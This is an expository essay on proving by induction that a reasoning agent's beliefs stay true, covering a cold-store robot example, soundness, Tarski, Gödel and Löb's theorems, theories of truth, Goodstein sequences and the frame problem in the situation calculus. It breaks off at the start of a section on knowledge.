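# Proving by induction that a reasoning agent's beliefs stay true

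## The argument, its terms and a small example

Some agents keep their beliefs as explicit sentences. Such an agent may be a robot, a computer program or a clerk with a ledger, as long as someone could list the sentences it accepts and say how each new one is added. Before the agent runs, its designer can try to prove that it will never hold a false belief. The proof has three premises: the agent's starting beliefs are true, its rules of reasoning never lead from truths to a falsehood, and its sensors report only truths. It follows that the agent will never acquire a false belief, however long it runs.

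Logicians and programmers worked out most of this argument for proofs and programs. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the fullest version for an agent with sensors, in a paper on self-modifying AI. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* announced the draft of that paper. The paper's "tiling" agents approve the building of new agents much like themselves, so the question of whether an agent's beliefs can be trusted comes up again with each new one.

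### The terms

The *belief pool* is the set of sentences an agent accepts at a given time. AI textbooks usually call it a "knowledge base", which is slightly misleading because a stored sentence may not be knowledge. The *environment* is whatever the sentences are about. For a robot that looks after a cold store, it includes the door, the compressor and the temperature of the room at every moment. A *time step* is one cycle of the agent's operation, in which it may add beliefs by inference or by sensing.

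A sentence is true in an environment if it describes that environment correctly, which depends on what its words refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* calls this information an interpretation, and counts a sentence as true in an interpretation if it is true when read that way. An interpretation sometimes has to include a time. In the encyclopedia's example, if a man kills all the pigeons in his loft today, "He is killing all of them" is true today but false tomorrow, because the pigeons will already be dead.

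A *sound inference rule* never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. UT Austin's *Getting at Truth* expresses this by saying that the premises must entail whatever the rule produces. For example, the rule that infers "B" from "if A then B" and "A" is sound, but the rule that infers "A" from "if A then B" and "B" is unsound, even though its conclusion will often be true. A *sound sensor* adds a sentence to the pool only when that sentence is true of the environment. It doesn't have to report anything, so a sensor with a cut wire that never adds a sentence is still sound.

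An argument that uses only sound rules is *valid*, but its conclusion is guaranteed to be true only if its premises are also true. In a table of examples in Earlham College's *Truth of Statements, Validity of Reasoning*, the only impossible combination is a valid argument with true premises and a false conclusion. "Dogs are cats, cats are birds, therefore dogs are birds" is valid, though its premises and conclusion are all false. "Cats are birds, birds are mammals, therefore cats are mammals" is also valid, and its conclusion is true even though both premises are false.

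Truth also differs from consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* defines a set of sentences as consistent if no one can deduce from it both a sentence and its negation. If every sentence in a pool is true and the rules are sound, the pool is consistent, since no environment makes a sentence and its negation both true. But a consistent pool can be entirely false, as when a robot in a warm room has only the belief "the room is cold".

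A set of rules is complete if it can derive everything that the premises entail. An agent with incomplete rules may miss some of these consequences, but this does not affect the argument, which shows only that the agent's beliefs are true. Even an agent with no beliefs meets that standard.

### Induction and invariants

An *invariant* is a property that holds at the start and that every step preserves. MIT OpenCourseWare's *State Machines* (2015) introduces the idea with a robot on an infinite grid. The robot starts at (0, 0) and moves one square diagonally at each step, so each coordinate goes up or down by 1. An invariant shows, without tracing any paths, that the robot can never reach (1, 0). The invariant is that the sum of the robot's coordinates is even. The sum starts at 0, and each move changes it by 2, 0 or −2, so it stays even. The coordinates of (1, 0) add up to 1, which is odd,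 so the robot can't get there.

The argument uses mathematical induction on the number of steps. If a property is true of the starting state, and every possible step preserves it, it is true of every state the machine can reach. The proof in *State machines* (Abel, Chapman and Demaine, 2024) covers all possible runs of the machine at once. This matters for a reasoning agent, which at most moments could draw any of a thousand inferences, because the designer does not need to predict which one it will draw.

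The MIT text credits the principle to the computer scientist Robert Floyd, who formulated it in 1967 to prove things about programs. His *Assigning Meanings to Programs* attaches a proposition to each connection in a program's flow of control, and requires that for every command, if the proposition before it is true, the proposition after it is true as well. It follows by induction on the number of commands executed that if the proposition at the program's entrance is true, the one at its exit will be true if the program gets there. When Floyd's colleague Albert Meyer first heard this, he privately wondered how someone so brilliant could be excited by such a trivial observation. He changed his mind only after many examples showed him how many programs the method could handle. The same reaction is reasonable here, since the induction is trivial and all the difficulty is in finding out whether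 its premises are true.

For the agent, the property is "every belief in the pool is true in the environment". With the first time step numbered 1, the argument runs:

- Base case: every belief in the pool at step 1 is true.
- Induction step: for any step u, if every belief in the pool at step u is true, then every belief in the pool at step u+1 is true.
- Conclusion: at every step, every belief in the pool is true.

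The main part of the proof is the induction step, which has one case for each way a sentence can come to be in the pool at step u+1. MIT OpenCourseWare handles a puzzle about jugs of water the same way, with one case for each kind of move (filling a jug, emptying it, or pouring one into the other).

A sentence in the pool at step u + 1 may have been inferred by applying a rule to sentences from the pool at step u. Those sentences are all true by assumption, so if the rule is sound, the new sentence is true too. The sentence may instead have come from a sensor, and a sound sensor adds only truths. Or it may already have been in the pool at step u, in which case it was true then and presumably still is. If the agent acquires beliefs in other ways, such as from a technician who types them in or a program that learns general rules from experience, the proof needs another case for each.

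Logicians use the same induction on proofs. LibreTexts' *Soundness for Derivations*, a chapter from Paul Teller's 1989 logic primer, applies it line by line to show that if the premises are true and every rule preserves truth, then the first conclusion is true, then the second, and so on to the last line. A proof starts with all its premises, but an agent with sensors keeps receiving new ones while it works, from a world that may be changing.

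### A cold store over three steps

A robot minds a refrigerated room. It starts at step 1 with two beliefs:

- Rule: "Whenever the door is open and the compressor is off at t, the room is warm at t+1."
- Compressor: "The compressor is off at step 1."

The agent has one sensor, a switch on the door, and can apply ordinary sound rules of logic. Suppose the environment changes as follows, with the compressor running from step 2 on.

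| Step | Door | Compressor | Room | Pool at this step | What the robot adds for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | off | cold | Rule, Compressor | "The door is open at step 1" (sensor) |
| 2 | open | running | warm | the above and the door report | "The room is warm at step 2" (inference) |
| 3 | shut | running | warm | the above and the conclusion about the room | nothing |

Both starting beliefs are true, which establishes the base case. The Rule is true because the door is open and the compressor is off only at step 1, and the room is warm at step 2. Between steps 1 and 2 the sensor adds a true report. Between steps 2 and 3 the robot sets t to 1 in the Rule, which gives "if the door is open and the compressor is off at step 1, the room is warm at step 2". It already believes both parts of the condition, so it infers that the room is warm at step 2.

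The table confirms the inference, but the designer did not need the column for the room. The Rule, the compressor belief and the door report were all true, so the conclusion had to be true as well. The robot reaches it at step 3, although the warming took place at step 2. This delay does not violate the invariant, which requires only that the belief be true.

### Three ways to get it wrong

Now suppose the compressor is running at step 1, contrary to the robot's starting belief, and the room stays cold. The sensor correctly reports that the door is open. The robot reasons exactly as before and wrongly concludes that the room is warm at step 2. The inference is sound, but the base case fails because the starting belief is false. The induction step assumes that all the current beliefs are true, so it can't show that the next ones will be.

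The error could have been in the Rule instead. On a January night, when the air outside is colder than the air in the store, opening the door and leaving the compressor idle won't warm the store. Someone can check a belief about the compressor at step 1 by looking, but the Rule covers every moment of the robot's working life. *Propositional Logic*, a textbook passage on logical agents, draws the same contrast using the wumpus, a smelly monster in a simple cave game. When the agent's smell sensor triggers the sentence "there is a smell here", the sentence is true because of how the agent produced it. "Wumpuses cause smells in neighbouring squares" lacks that backing because it comes from learning, which can go wrong. For example, wumpuses might not smell on February 29, when they take their baths.

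A false starting belief can also lead to a true conclusion. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the compressor is not running and concludes that the room will warm. If the afternoon is hot enough, an open door may warm the room even while the compressor runs. A manager who then checks the thermometer will find the conclusion correct and may not notice the false belief behind it.

In the next case, the starting beliefs are true again but the sensor is broken. The door is shut at step 1, but the switch has jammed and adds "the door is open at step 1" to the pool. Because the door is shut, the insulated room stays cold through step 2 even though the compressor was briefly off. The base case now holds, but the sensing case fails between steps 1 and 2. One step later, a valid inference from the false belief adds a second false belief. The pool will not recover by itself, because this robot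 never deletes anything and a false sentence about step 1 will always be false.

The robot's pools are consistent and word-for-word identical in the sound run, the run with the misdescribed compressor and the run with the jammed switch. Neither the designer nor the robot could tell which run was under way by inspecting the stored sentences, because the runs differ only in the environment.

The remaining way for a belief to become false requires no fault. It can happen in the original environment, with a working switch, if the sensor adds the sentence "the door is open" without specifying a step. The sentence is true when the sensor reads the door at step 1, and it is still true at step 2. Before step 3, a driver pulls the door shut. The sentence is still in the pool but is now false, even though the starting beliefs were true, the sensor reported correctly, and the robot drew no bad inference.

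The proof failed in the case that seemed to need no argument, the one about sentences already in the pool. That case assumes that a sentence true at step u is still true at step u+1, but whether "the door is open" stays true depends on the driver. A *dated sentence*, which names the time it is about, avoids this problem because "the door is open at step 1" stays true whatever anyone does to the door afterwards. Standard designs already do something like this. Roch's teaching slides, *Logical Agents*, describe an agent that stamps each sensor report with the time as it stores it. But a robot with only old dated reports may have no belief about whether the door is open *now*. From 1969 onwards, researchers did a good deal of work on how an agent should reason about facts that change.

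### Who is arguing

The robot's beliefs are about a door, a compressor and a room. It has no beliefs about its sensor, rules or pool, and it never concludes that all its beliefs are true. The designer draws that conclusion in what logicians call a *metatheory*, a theory about the agent that is distinct from the theory the agent reasons in.

The designer has to defend the premises, because the principle is conditional. Lecture slides from the University of Washington state that if a knowledge base is true in the real world, then so is anything that a sound procedure derives from it. In the cold store, the designer has to believe that the Rule is true, that the compressor is off at step 1, that the switch works, that the logic is sound, that sentences enter the pool only by inference and sensing, and that every sentence there is dated or otherwise permanent. If any of these beliefs is false,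 the designer may reason validly to a false conclusion, as the robot did with the jammed switch.

This argument is partly circular. A designer who writes the Rule into the robot because they believe it, and then certifies it as true because of that same belief, has checked nothing. If the designer has forgotten about January, they can still complete the proof. But the argument is useful because "This robot will never believe anything false" is a claim about an unlimited number of sentences that no one has yet seen, and the induction reduces it to a few claims that a person can examine one at a time.

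Each of them is harder to settle than it looks. One example is the word "true". For two starting beliefs, the designer can do without it and assert the Rule and the fact about the compressor. But to say that every sentence the robot will ever accept is true, the designer needs a general notion of truth for the robot's sentences. It is then unclear where that notion comes from, and whether an agent could apply it to its own beliefs or to those of a successor that reasons just as it does.

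An agent that has to act needs beliefs about the present as well as dated reports about the past. Because the world can change while the agent is drawing a conclusion, the designer has to show what justifies those beliefs. Sensor reports also rest on assumptions. A door switch responds to a magnet, so someone has to establish that the magnet moves with the door. Real sensors also fail now and then. If each report is right 99 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that a hundred reports are all true is about 37 percent. The designer therefore has to decide what to try to prove about an agent whose inputs are only probably true.

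Hoare (1969) cautioned that properties proved of a computer program need not hold unless the program runs on an implementation that satisfies the axioms used in the proof. The same applies to the cold-store robot. Its designer has reasoned about rules of logic, and someone still has to check that the robot's circuit board carries out those rules.

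## From the 1930s: proving that logic preserves truth, and why a system cannot do it for itself

The induction about the cold-store robot relied on the concept of truth and on the claim that the robot's logic preserves it. Logicians made both precise in the 1930s. They also found that a designer can make this argument about another reasoning system, but that no sufficiently strong, consistent system can complete it about itself.

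### Truth in a structure

Alfred Tarski published a general definition of truth in 1935, which works upwards from short sentences to long ones. In its modern form it starts with a *structure*: a collection of objects, together with a reading of the vocabulary that settles which object each name stands for and which objects each predicate applies to. For the cold store, the objects are the door, the compressor, the room and the time steps, and the predicate "is open at" applies to the door and step 1. The definition then has a clause for each way of building a sentence:

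- A sentence that applies a predicate to named objects is true if the predicate does apply to them.
- "Not A" is true if A is not true.
- "A and B" is true if A is true and B is true.
- "If A then B" is true if A is not true or B is true.
- "For every x, A(x)" is true if A(x) holds of every object in the collection.

The last clause needs more care, because "A(x)" has no truth value until x is given a value, and an object may have no name to substitute for x. Tarski therefore began with assignments, which give an object to each variable. An assignment *satisfies* "for every x, A(x)" if A(x) is satisfied by every assignment that differs from it at most in the object given to x. Heck's *The Strength of Truth-Theories* writes out clauses of this kind for arithmetic. Since every number has a numeral, arithmetic also allows a simpler clause, which makes "for every x, A(x)" true if A(0), A(1),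 A(2) and so on are all true.

### The soundness proof

The soundness theorem states that if the premises of a derivation are true in a structure, the conclusion is also true in that structure. A derivation is a finite list of sentences, and each line is a premise, a logical axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. A common textbook system relies mainly on the rule *modus ponens*, which infers B from A and "if A then B".

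The proof is the line-by-line induction from Teller's primer. Suppose that every line before line k is true in the structure. If line k is a premise, it is true by assumption. If it is a logical axiom, the clauses show that it is true in every structure. For example, "if A then (if B then A)" could fail only if A were true and "if B then A" were not. But "if B then A" fails only when A is not true, so this can't happen.

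Suppose line k is B, and it follows by modus ponens from two earlier lines, A and "if A then B". Both earlier lines are true by hypothesis. By the clause for "if", "if A then B" is true only if A is not true or B is true. Since A is true, B is true. The rules for "every" and "some" need their own cases, and once the proof has covered them all, it shows that every line is true, including the last.

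The case for modus ponens itself used modus ponens, or something very like it, so the proof won't persuade anyone who doubts the rule. The same method can also "prove" that a bad rule preserves truth. Suppose a logician accepts the unsound rule that infers A from "if A then B" and B. To show that it preserves truth, the logician supposes that "if A then B" and B are both true. Then if A is true, B is true, and B is true. The bad rule now yields "A is true". *Field's Logic of Truth*, a discussion of the philosopher Hartry Field's book *Saving Truth from Paradox*, gives an ordinary soundness proof little weight because unsound theories routinely prove their own soundness. The theorem is useful to a designer who already trusts the logic of the metatheory and wants to check whether a particular list of rules, as written, preserves truth.

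### One claim about infinitely many sentences

The hypothesis "every line before k is true" covers sentences that nobody has listed. For a single sentence, as with the robot's two starting beliefs, the designer can do without the word "true":

"If the pool contains 'the door is open at step 1', then the door is open at step 1."

There is one such statement for each sentence the robot could accept, but a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of them. The induction also needs a single property of the pool that the designer can assume at step u and establish at step u+1, which an endless list of separate statements does not provide. A *truth predicate*, an expression "x is true" that applies to quoted sentences, lets the designer state this property in one sentence: "for every sentence x, if the pool contains x at step u, then x is true".

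The designer also needs general laws about the new word "true". Tarski already saw that assuming every equivalence of the form "'A' is true if and only if A" is too weak to provide them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) explains. For any two particular sentences, the equivalences show that their conjunction is true if both of them are. But they do not prove that *every* conjunction of two truths is true, because any proof uses only finitely many equivalences, and these constrain "true" for only finitely many sentences. Logicians therefore turn the clauses of Tarski's definition into axioms, called the *compositional axioms*. Each is a single sentence about all sentences, such as "for all A and B, 'A and B' is true if and only if A is true and B is true".

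Arithmetic can do part of this work without a new word for truth. The usual theory, *Peano arithmetic*, has axioms for zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for each formula of its language. Giving each sentence a code number turns statements about sentences into statements about numbers. For sentences up to any fixed complexity, a logician can write an arithmetical formula that picks out the codes of the true ones. With these formulas, Peano arithmetic can prove, for each sentence A separately, "if A is provable in pure logic, then A". It can also prove the consistency of each finite set of its own axioms. But more complex sentences need longer formulas, and no single arithmetical formula picks out all the true sentences.

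### Tarski, Gödel and Löb

Let T be a consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Let □A be the arithmetical sentence expressing that T proves A, and let → mean "if … then" and ↔ mean "if and only if". Three theorems limit what T can do.

- Tarski's undefinability theorem: no formula W(x) in T's language lets T prove "W('A') ↔ A" for every sentence A of that language.
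- Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931): T does not prove its own consistency, which one can express as "not □(0=1)".
- Löb's theorem (1955): if T proves □A → A, then T proves A.

All three rest on the diagonal lemma, which says that for any formula F(x) there is a sentence S such that T proves S ↔ F('S'). Tarski's theorem follows. If W existed, the lemma would give a sentence S that T proves equivalent to "not W('S')". But T would also prove S equivalent to W('S'), so T would be inconsistent. This is the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") in arithmetical form.

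Löb's theorem answered a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952 about a sentence equivalent to its own provability: does T prove it? By Löb's theorem it does. The proof uses three facts about □:

- D1. If T proves A, then T proves □A. Checking a finite proof is a calculation, and T can reproduce it.
- D2. T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given proofs of A → B and of A, one puts them end to end and adds a line of modus ponens.
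- D3. T proves □A → □□A. This is D1 carried out inside T.

The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* warns that D3 takes about a dozen tedious pages to check for Peano arithmetic. With the three facts in hand, its proof of Löb's theorem needs only 12 lines. Assume that T proves □A → A. Then T proves each of the following:

1. S ↔ (□S → A). The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence S for which this holds.
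2. S → (□S → A). This is half of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → A)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □S → □(□S → A), from line 3 by D2.
5. □S → (□□S → □A), from line 4 by D2 again.
6. □S → □□S, by D3.
7. □S → □A, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □A → A. This is the assumption.
9. □S → A, from lines 7 and 8.
10. S, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. □S, from line 10 by D1.
12. A, from lines 9 and 11.

The proof first uses the assumption at line 8, to turn "if S is provable, A is provable" into "if S is provable, A". S is equivalent to this second statement, so T proves S, and A follows.

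Gödel's second theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves its own consistency, "not □(0=1)". T then proves □(0=1) → 0=1 by ordinary logic, and therefore proves 0=1 by Löb's theorem, so T is inconsistent.

### Running the argument inside the theory

Heck summarises the soundness argument for arithmetic. The axioms of Peano arithmetic are true, and its rules preserve truth, so all its theorems are true. "0=1" is not true, so it isn't a theorem, and Peano arithmetic is consistent. Most mathematicians would accept every step. But if someone could formalise this argument in a theory T and apply it to T itself, T would prove "every sentence that T proves is true". Together with the equivalences for "true", this would give □A → A for every A, a family of statements called the *soundness schema* for T. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove every A, including 0=1.

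So a consistent T can prove only those instances of the soundness schema whose A it already proves, and these provide no reassurance. T's inability to prove the other instances is no reason to doubt its soundness. If T is sound, every instance is true, and a designer working in a stronger metatheory may be able to prove them all. An agent that builds a successor with the same theory as its own has no stronger metatheory to use, which leads to the Löbian obstacle.

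In Peano arithmetic, the argument fails almost immediately because, by Tarski's theorem, the language has no truth predicate for all its sentences. A designer can avoid this by adding a new predicate, "true", with the compositional axioms, and applying it only to sentences that do not contain it. The extended theory can then state that all of Peano arithmetic's theorems are true, but it may not be able to prove it.

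### Where the strength comes from

Adding the word "true" to Peano arithmetic with the compositional axioms alone (the laws for "and", "not" and "every") yields no new theorems about numbers, so the extended theory cannot prove Peano arithmetic consistent. Kotlarski, Krajewski and Lachlan proved in 1981 that a closely related theory yields no new theorems, and Enayat and Visser, and separately Leigh, found more elementary proofs in 2015.

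The soundness proof fails there for lack of induction. Peano arithmetic has an induction axiom for each formula in its original language, but "every line up to line k is true" contains the new word "true", so none of those axioms covers it. Once the designer adds induction for all formulas containing "true", the theory proves that every theorem of Peano arithmetic is true and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

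In set theory, a system can prove the base case and the induction step of an argument and still be unable to prove the conclusion. Gödel–Bernays class theory (GB) extends the standard theory of sets, Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), with classes, which are collections that may be too big to be sets. Enayat (2025), in *The Mostowski Bridge*, revisits a construction in GB that Andrzej Mostowski published in 1950. Call a number k good if some class correctly sorts the true from the untrue among all set-theoretic formulas with at most k levels of nested structure. GB proves that 1 is good, because formulas with one level only compare two sets or place one inside another. It also proves that if k is good then k+1 is good, because the truth of a formula depends on the truth of its parts. Ordinary induction would then show that every number is good, but GB cannot prove this because it has no induction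 axiom for this property, which is defined by the existence of a class.

Mostowski's construction gives GB a formula that behaves as a truth predicate for each individual sentence of set theory. But everything GB proves about sets is already provable in ZF, so by Gödel's theorem GB can't prove ZF consistent. Enayat shows that GB can't even prove that all of ZF's axioms count as true under Mostowski's formula.

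To prove that everything arithmetic proves is true, it is enough to have induction for statements about truth of the form "for every number x, …", with only bounded quantifiers after that. *Notes on bounded induction for the compositional truth predicate* (Wcisło and Łełyk, 2017) outlines the proof, a direct induction on the length of derivations. The harder case was *bounded* induction, which covers only formulas whose every quantifier has a stated limit, as in "for every x below y". Henryk Kotlarski had published a proof that bounded induction for "true" was enough, but Albert Visser and Richard Heck each noticed a gap in it, and after that nobody knew whether the result was correct.

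Wcisło and Łełyk settled the question of strength by a different route. They started with the arithmetical formulas that define truth up to each level of complexity c. For each c, they formed a new predicate that applies to a sentence if "the level-c formula holds of this sentence" is true. Bounded induction is enough to show that every induction axiom of Peano arithmetic is true. Since the level-c formula is arithmetical, the new predicate at level c therefore obeys induction for formulas of any complexity. The usual proof by induction on the length of a derivation then works at a level high enough for that derivation. Finally, they joined the levels into a single second truth predicate and showed that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true in this second sense and that logic preserves this kind of truth. So even bounded induction makes the theory stronger than Peano arithmetic and lets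 it prove Peano arithmetic consistent.

Results of this kind also separate the base case of the soundness argument from its induction step. The table shows the effect of adding each one to the compositional axioms as an assumption, with no other induction for "true".

| Added assumption | Over Peano arithmetic | Over ZF |
|---|---|---|
| All the theory's axioms are true | Nothing new about numbers | Nothing new about sets |
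| Logic leads only from truths to truths | Proves Peano arithmetic consistent | Nothing new about sets |
| Both | Proves Peano arithmetic consistent | Proves ZF consistent |

In arithmetic, the claim that logic preserves truth implies that the axioms are true. Suppose A(0) is true, and so is "if A(n) then A(n+1)" for every n. Starting from A(0), a thousand applications of modus ponens give A(1,000). If logic preserves truth, A(1,000) is true, and the same argument works for every other number. So the induction axioms are true, and they are the only infinite family of axioms in Peano arithmetic.

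ZF's infinite family consists of axioms of replacement, for which no such shortcut exists. Enayat explains that adding the compositional axioms to ZF, along with full induction over the natural numbers for formulas containing "true", yields no new theorems about sets. The missing premise is that ZF's axioms are true. Heck warns against judging truth axioms in general by what they do to Peano arithmetic, which is a special case because it proves the consistency of each finite part of itself. A designer therefore can't assume that strengthening the induction will always be enough.

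### Theories that contain their own truth predicate

So far "true" has applied only to sentences that don't contain the word. An agent might need to apply it more widely, since it may have beliefs about whether its other beliefs are true. Several theories of truth allow this. By Gödel's theorem, the soundness argument must fail at some step when applied to the whole of such a theory, even though it appears to work. Hartry Field found in a 2006 article in *Mind* that which step fails depends on the theory of truth. In many cases, the theory proves that one of its own axioms is not true or that one of its own rules does not always preserve truth.

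Two examples in Field's *What is Logical Validity?* show how this can happen. Let L be a liar sentence, equivalent to "L is not true". On one popular approach, L is neither true nor false, so the theorist asserts that L is not true. That assertion is equivalent to L, so the theorist has asserted both L and that L is not true. By the theorist's own account, then, not every sentence they accept is true, even though they made no mistake in reasoning.

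The other example is a Curry sentence K, which is equivalent to "if K is true, then 0=1". From K one can infer that K is true, and from these two together that 0=1. Ordinary logic then allows one to assert "if K is true, then 0=1" without assuming K. That statement is equivalent to K, so 0=1 follows. Many theories of truth accept the derivation of 0=1 from K and block only the step from that derivation to the "if" statement. But to say that the derivation preserves truth, one would have to assert that if K is true then "0=1" is true, which amounts to K. So anyone who holds such a theory reasons in a way that they cannot describe as preserving truth.

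Field concludes that a valid inference should not be defined as one that necessarily preserves truth. That would be a serious problem for the soundness argument, whose induction step is the claim that the rules preserve truth. Murzi and Shapiro (2015), in *Validity and truth-preservation*, answer that the standard arguments for this conclusion fail if we restrict *contraction*, the principle that lets a reasoner use a single premise more than once. The derivation from K uses K twice, once as a sentence to call true and once as a conditional. Their solution keeps the link between validity and truth but gives up a principle that nearly all ordinary reasoning relies on.

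Field's survey also left out a case. Davey (2021), in *A Note on the Unprovability of Consistency in Formal Theories of Truth*, considers theories that do not prove any of their axioms false or any of their rules unreliable. One of Davey's examples has full induction, including for formulas that contain "true". It has axioms stating that "0=1" is not true, that the axioms of logic are true and that the rules of logic preserve truth. For each axiom, it also has a second axiom stating that the first is true, a third stating that the second is true, and so on.

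The theory still cannot complete the argument, because it cannot prove the single statement "all my axioms are true". It can prove each axiom true separately, but there are infinitely many, and a proof can mention only finitely many of them. If there were finitely many axioms, the theory could prove each one true, complete the induction and prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out for a consistent theory. Davey therefore attributes the failure to the fact that no finite list of axioms is enough for the theory. As before, the theory can prove a statement for each sentence but not one statement about all of them, this time in the base case of the induction.

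*Field’s Logic of Truth* defends classical logic on the grounds that a theory with enough induction proves each instance of "if A is provable in pure logic, then A". Field had objected that a consistent theory with finitely many axioms can't prove all of these instances. If C is the conjunction of the theory's axioms, one instance is "if 'not C' is provable in pure logic, then not C". The theory proves C, so if it also proved this instance, it could conclude that pure logic does not prove "not C". It would then have proved its own consistency, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem. *Field’s Logic of Truth* replies that the finite theories in question have only a restricted form of induction, so the example shows only that a mathematician can't prove soundness after giving up the main tool for proving it. The reply seems right to me about induction, but Field's claim that these finite theories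 can't prove every instance still stands.

Whittle (2017), in *Proving Unprovability*, questions how much Gödel's theorem rules out. Someone who accepts a theory usually also accepts that it is consistent, so it should be possible to extend the theory so that it proves its own consistency. Whittle adds a new predicate, "provable", intended to mean provable in the extended theory, and models its axioms on successful theories of truth. The resulting theories prove, for example, that they never prove both a sentence and its negation. Gödel's theorem does not rule this out because the new predicate need not satisfy D1, D2 and D3. Whittle regards these conditions as desirable but negotiable, much as philosophers came to regard the assumptions behind Tarski's theorem.

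Whittle rejects easier ways to get a theory that proves its own consistency. One is to count a derivation as a proof only if no derivation of the same length or shorter reaches the opposite conclusion. A theory with this filter is consistent by construction and can prove that it is. But the same is true of Gottlob Frege's system of 1893 with the filter added, even though that system is inconsistent without it, so the proof is no evidence that the underlying axioms are any good. Whittle's own theories don't rely on such a filter, but Gödel's theorem still applies to the old arithmetical sentence "not □(0=1)". An ordinary classical theory of this kind therefore can't prove that whatever is provable in the arithmetical sense is "provable" in the new one. That link matters a great deal to a designer who wants assurance about the derivations an agent will actually produce.

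### Adding soundness as an axiom

The more common repair is to accept the soundness of T as a new axiom. A mathematician who believes the axioms of T and trusts its logic already believes that T is consistent, so accepting the new axiom requires no change of mind. Gödel remarked in a 1951 lecture that such a person has a mathematical insight that does not follow from the axioms. Programmers who verify proof checkers likewise have to assume something beyond the logic they are checking.

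The result is a new theory, T1, which proves that T is sound. T1 does not prove its own soundness, so one can add that as well to get T2, and so on. One can then combine all the finite stages into a single theory and start again. Alan Turing studied such sequences in 1939 and found that, for any true statement that every number passes some computable test, the sequence can be continued just past the finite stages in a way that proves the statement. Solomon Feferman showed in 1962 that with a stronger soundness axiom at each stage, such sequences prove every truth of arithmetic.

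These results are weaker than they sound. Past the finite stages, one has to describe which theories to combine, and different descriptions of the same stage can produce different theorems. Turing's proof encodes the desired truth in the description, so choosing the right description requires already knowing that truth. The sequence also doesn't reassure a sceptic, because each new axiom is only as trustworthy as the theory whose reliability it asserts.

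### Goodstein sequences

Still, a single soundness axiom can prove something of mathematical interest. To form a *Goodstein sequence*, we start with a number and write it as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. We replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1 to get the next term. Then we write that term in powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and keeps growing for a very long time, but it eventually falls to 0, after more than 10 to the power of 121 million steps.

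Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. The proof replaces the base at each stage with ω, the first of the infinite *ordinals*, which continue the counting order past the finite numbers. The sequence from 4 then becomes ω^ω, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, ω²·2 + ω·2, and so on. Changing the base does not change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. No sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so the original sequence must stop, and it stops only at 0.

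Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic can't prove Goodstein's theorem. It can prove every individual case. For any given starting number, the ordinals stay below some fixed tower of ω's, and Peano arithmetic can prove that every descent from that tower ends. Larger starting numbers need taller towers and different proofs, and no one proof in Peano arithmetic covers every tower. But there is a mechanical recipe for writing the proof that a given case needs, and Peano arithmetic can prove that the recipe works. It therefore proves the first of these statements but not the second:

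- For every n, Peano arithmetic proves that the sequence from n reaches 0.
- For every n, the sequence from n reaches 0.

The two statements differ only by the soundness of Peano arithmetic. If we add the axiom that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true, along with the compositional axioms for "true", the second statement follows from the first in a couple of lines.

The soundness schema, with its separate statement for each sentence, would not have been enough to prove Goodstein's theorem. If Peano arithmetic proves A, then it already proves the instance "if Peano arithmetic proves A, then A". If it doesn't prove A, that instance follows from the true statement that no number is the code of a proof of A. Goodstein's theorem remains unprovable even with every true statement of that kind added to Peano arithmetic. An agent could therefore accept every instance of the schema, know that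 it can prove any given case of Goodstein's theorem, and still be unable to conclude that all the cases hold.

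## From 1969: agents that sense and act in a changing world

The theorems of the 1930s are mostly about numbers and sets, which stay the same while someone reasons about them. The cold-store robot has to reason about a door that a driver may pull shut at any moment. AI researchers call a fact like "the door is open" a *fluent*, because its truth can change over time.

### What an action leaves alone

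In 1963 John McCarthy proposed a language for reasoning about fluents, the *situation calculus*, and in 1969 he and Patrick Hayes developed it. In the form that became standard, a situation is a history of actions. S0 is the situation before anything has happened, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Every statement about a fluent specifies the situation it describes. In a store with a front door and a back door, BackOpen(S0) means that the back door is open at the start, and BackOpen(do(open-back, S0)) means that it is open after someone opens it.

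A sentence that names its situation stays true, just as a dated sentence does. If a driver later shuts the back door, that creates a longer history with a different name, and the sentence about S0 remains true. An agent can also use these names to ask what would be true after an action that nobody performs, which dates alone do not allow. But the agent still has to work out which situation it is in. Moore observed in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Action* (1980) that a planner cannot use the fact that something is true at time T unless it can tell whether T is now.

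McCarthy and Hayes noticed that a list of what each action changes is not enough to predict the state of the world afterwards. If a designer writes down only that dropping a fragile object breaks it, it doesn't follow that the object keeps its colour, or that the other objects in the room stay whole. The designer has to state these facts separately, in *frame axioms*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a designer with M actions and N properties may need almost M × N frame axioms, since most actions don't change most properties. For a hundred of each, that is nearly ten thousand. The *frame problem* is the problem of finding a compact way to state all these facts.

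Raymond Reiter published a widely used solution in 1991, which needs only one axiom for each fluent. The axiom for the back door is:

BackOpen(do(a, s)) ↔ a is open-back, or BackOpen(s) and a is not shut-back

In other words, the back door is open after an action if the action opened it, or if it was open before and the action did not shut it. This one axiom covers every action, including those that have nothing to do with doors, such as electing a new prime minister of Canada (an example from *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, by Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque). It is correct only if the designer has listed every action that can open or shut the door.

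### Knowledge as a set of possible situations

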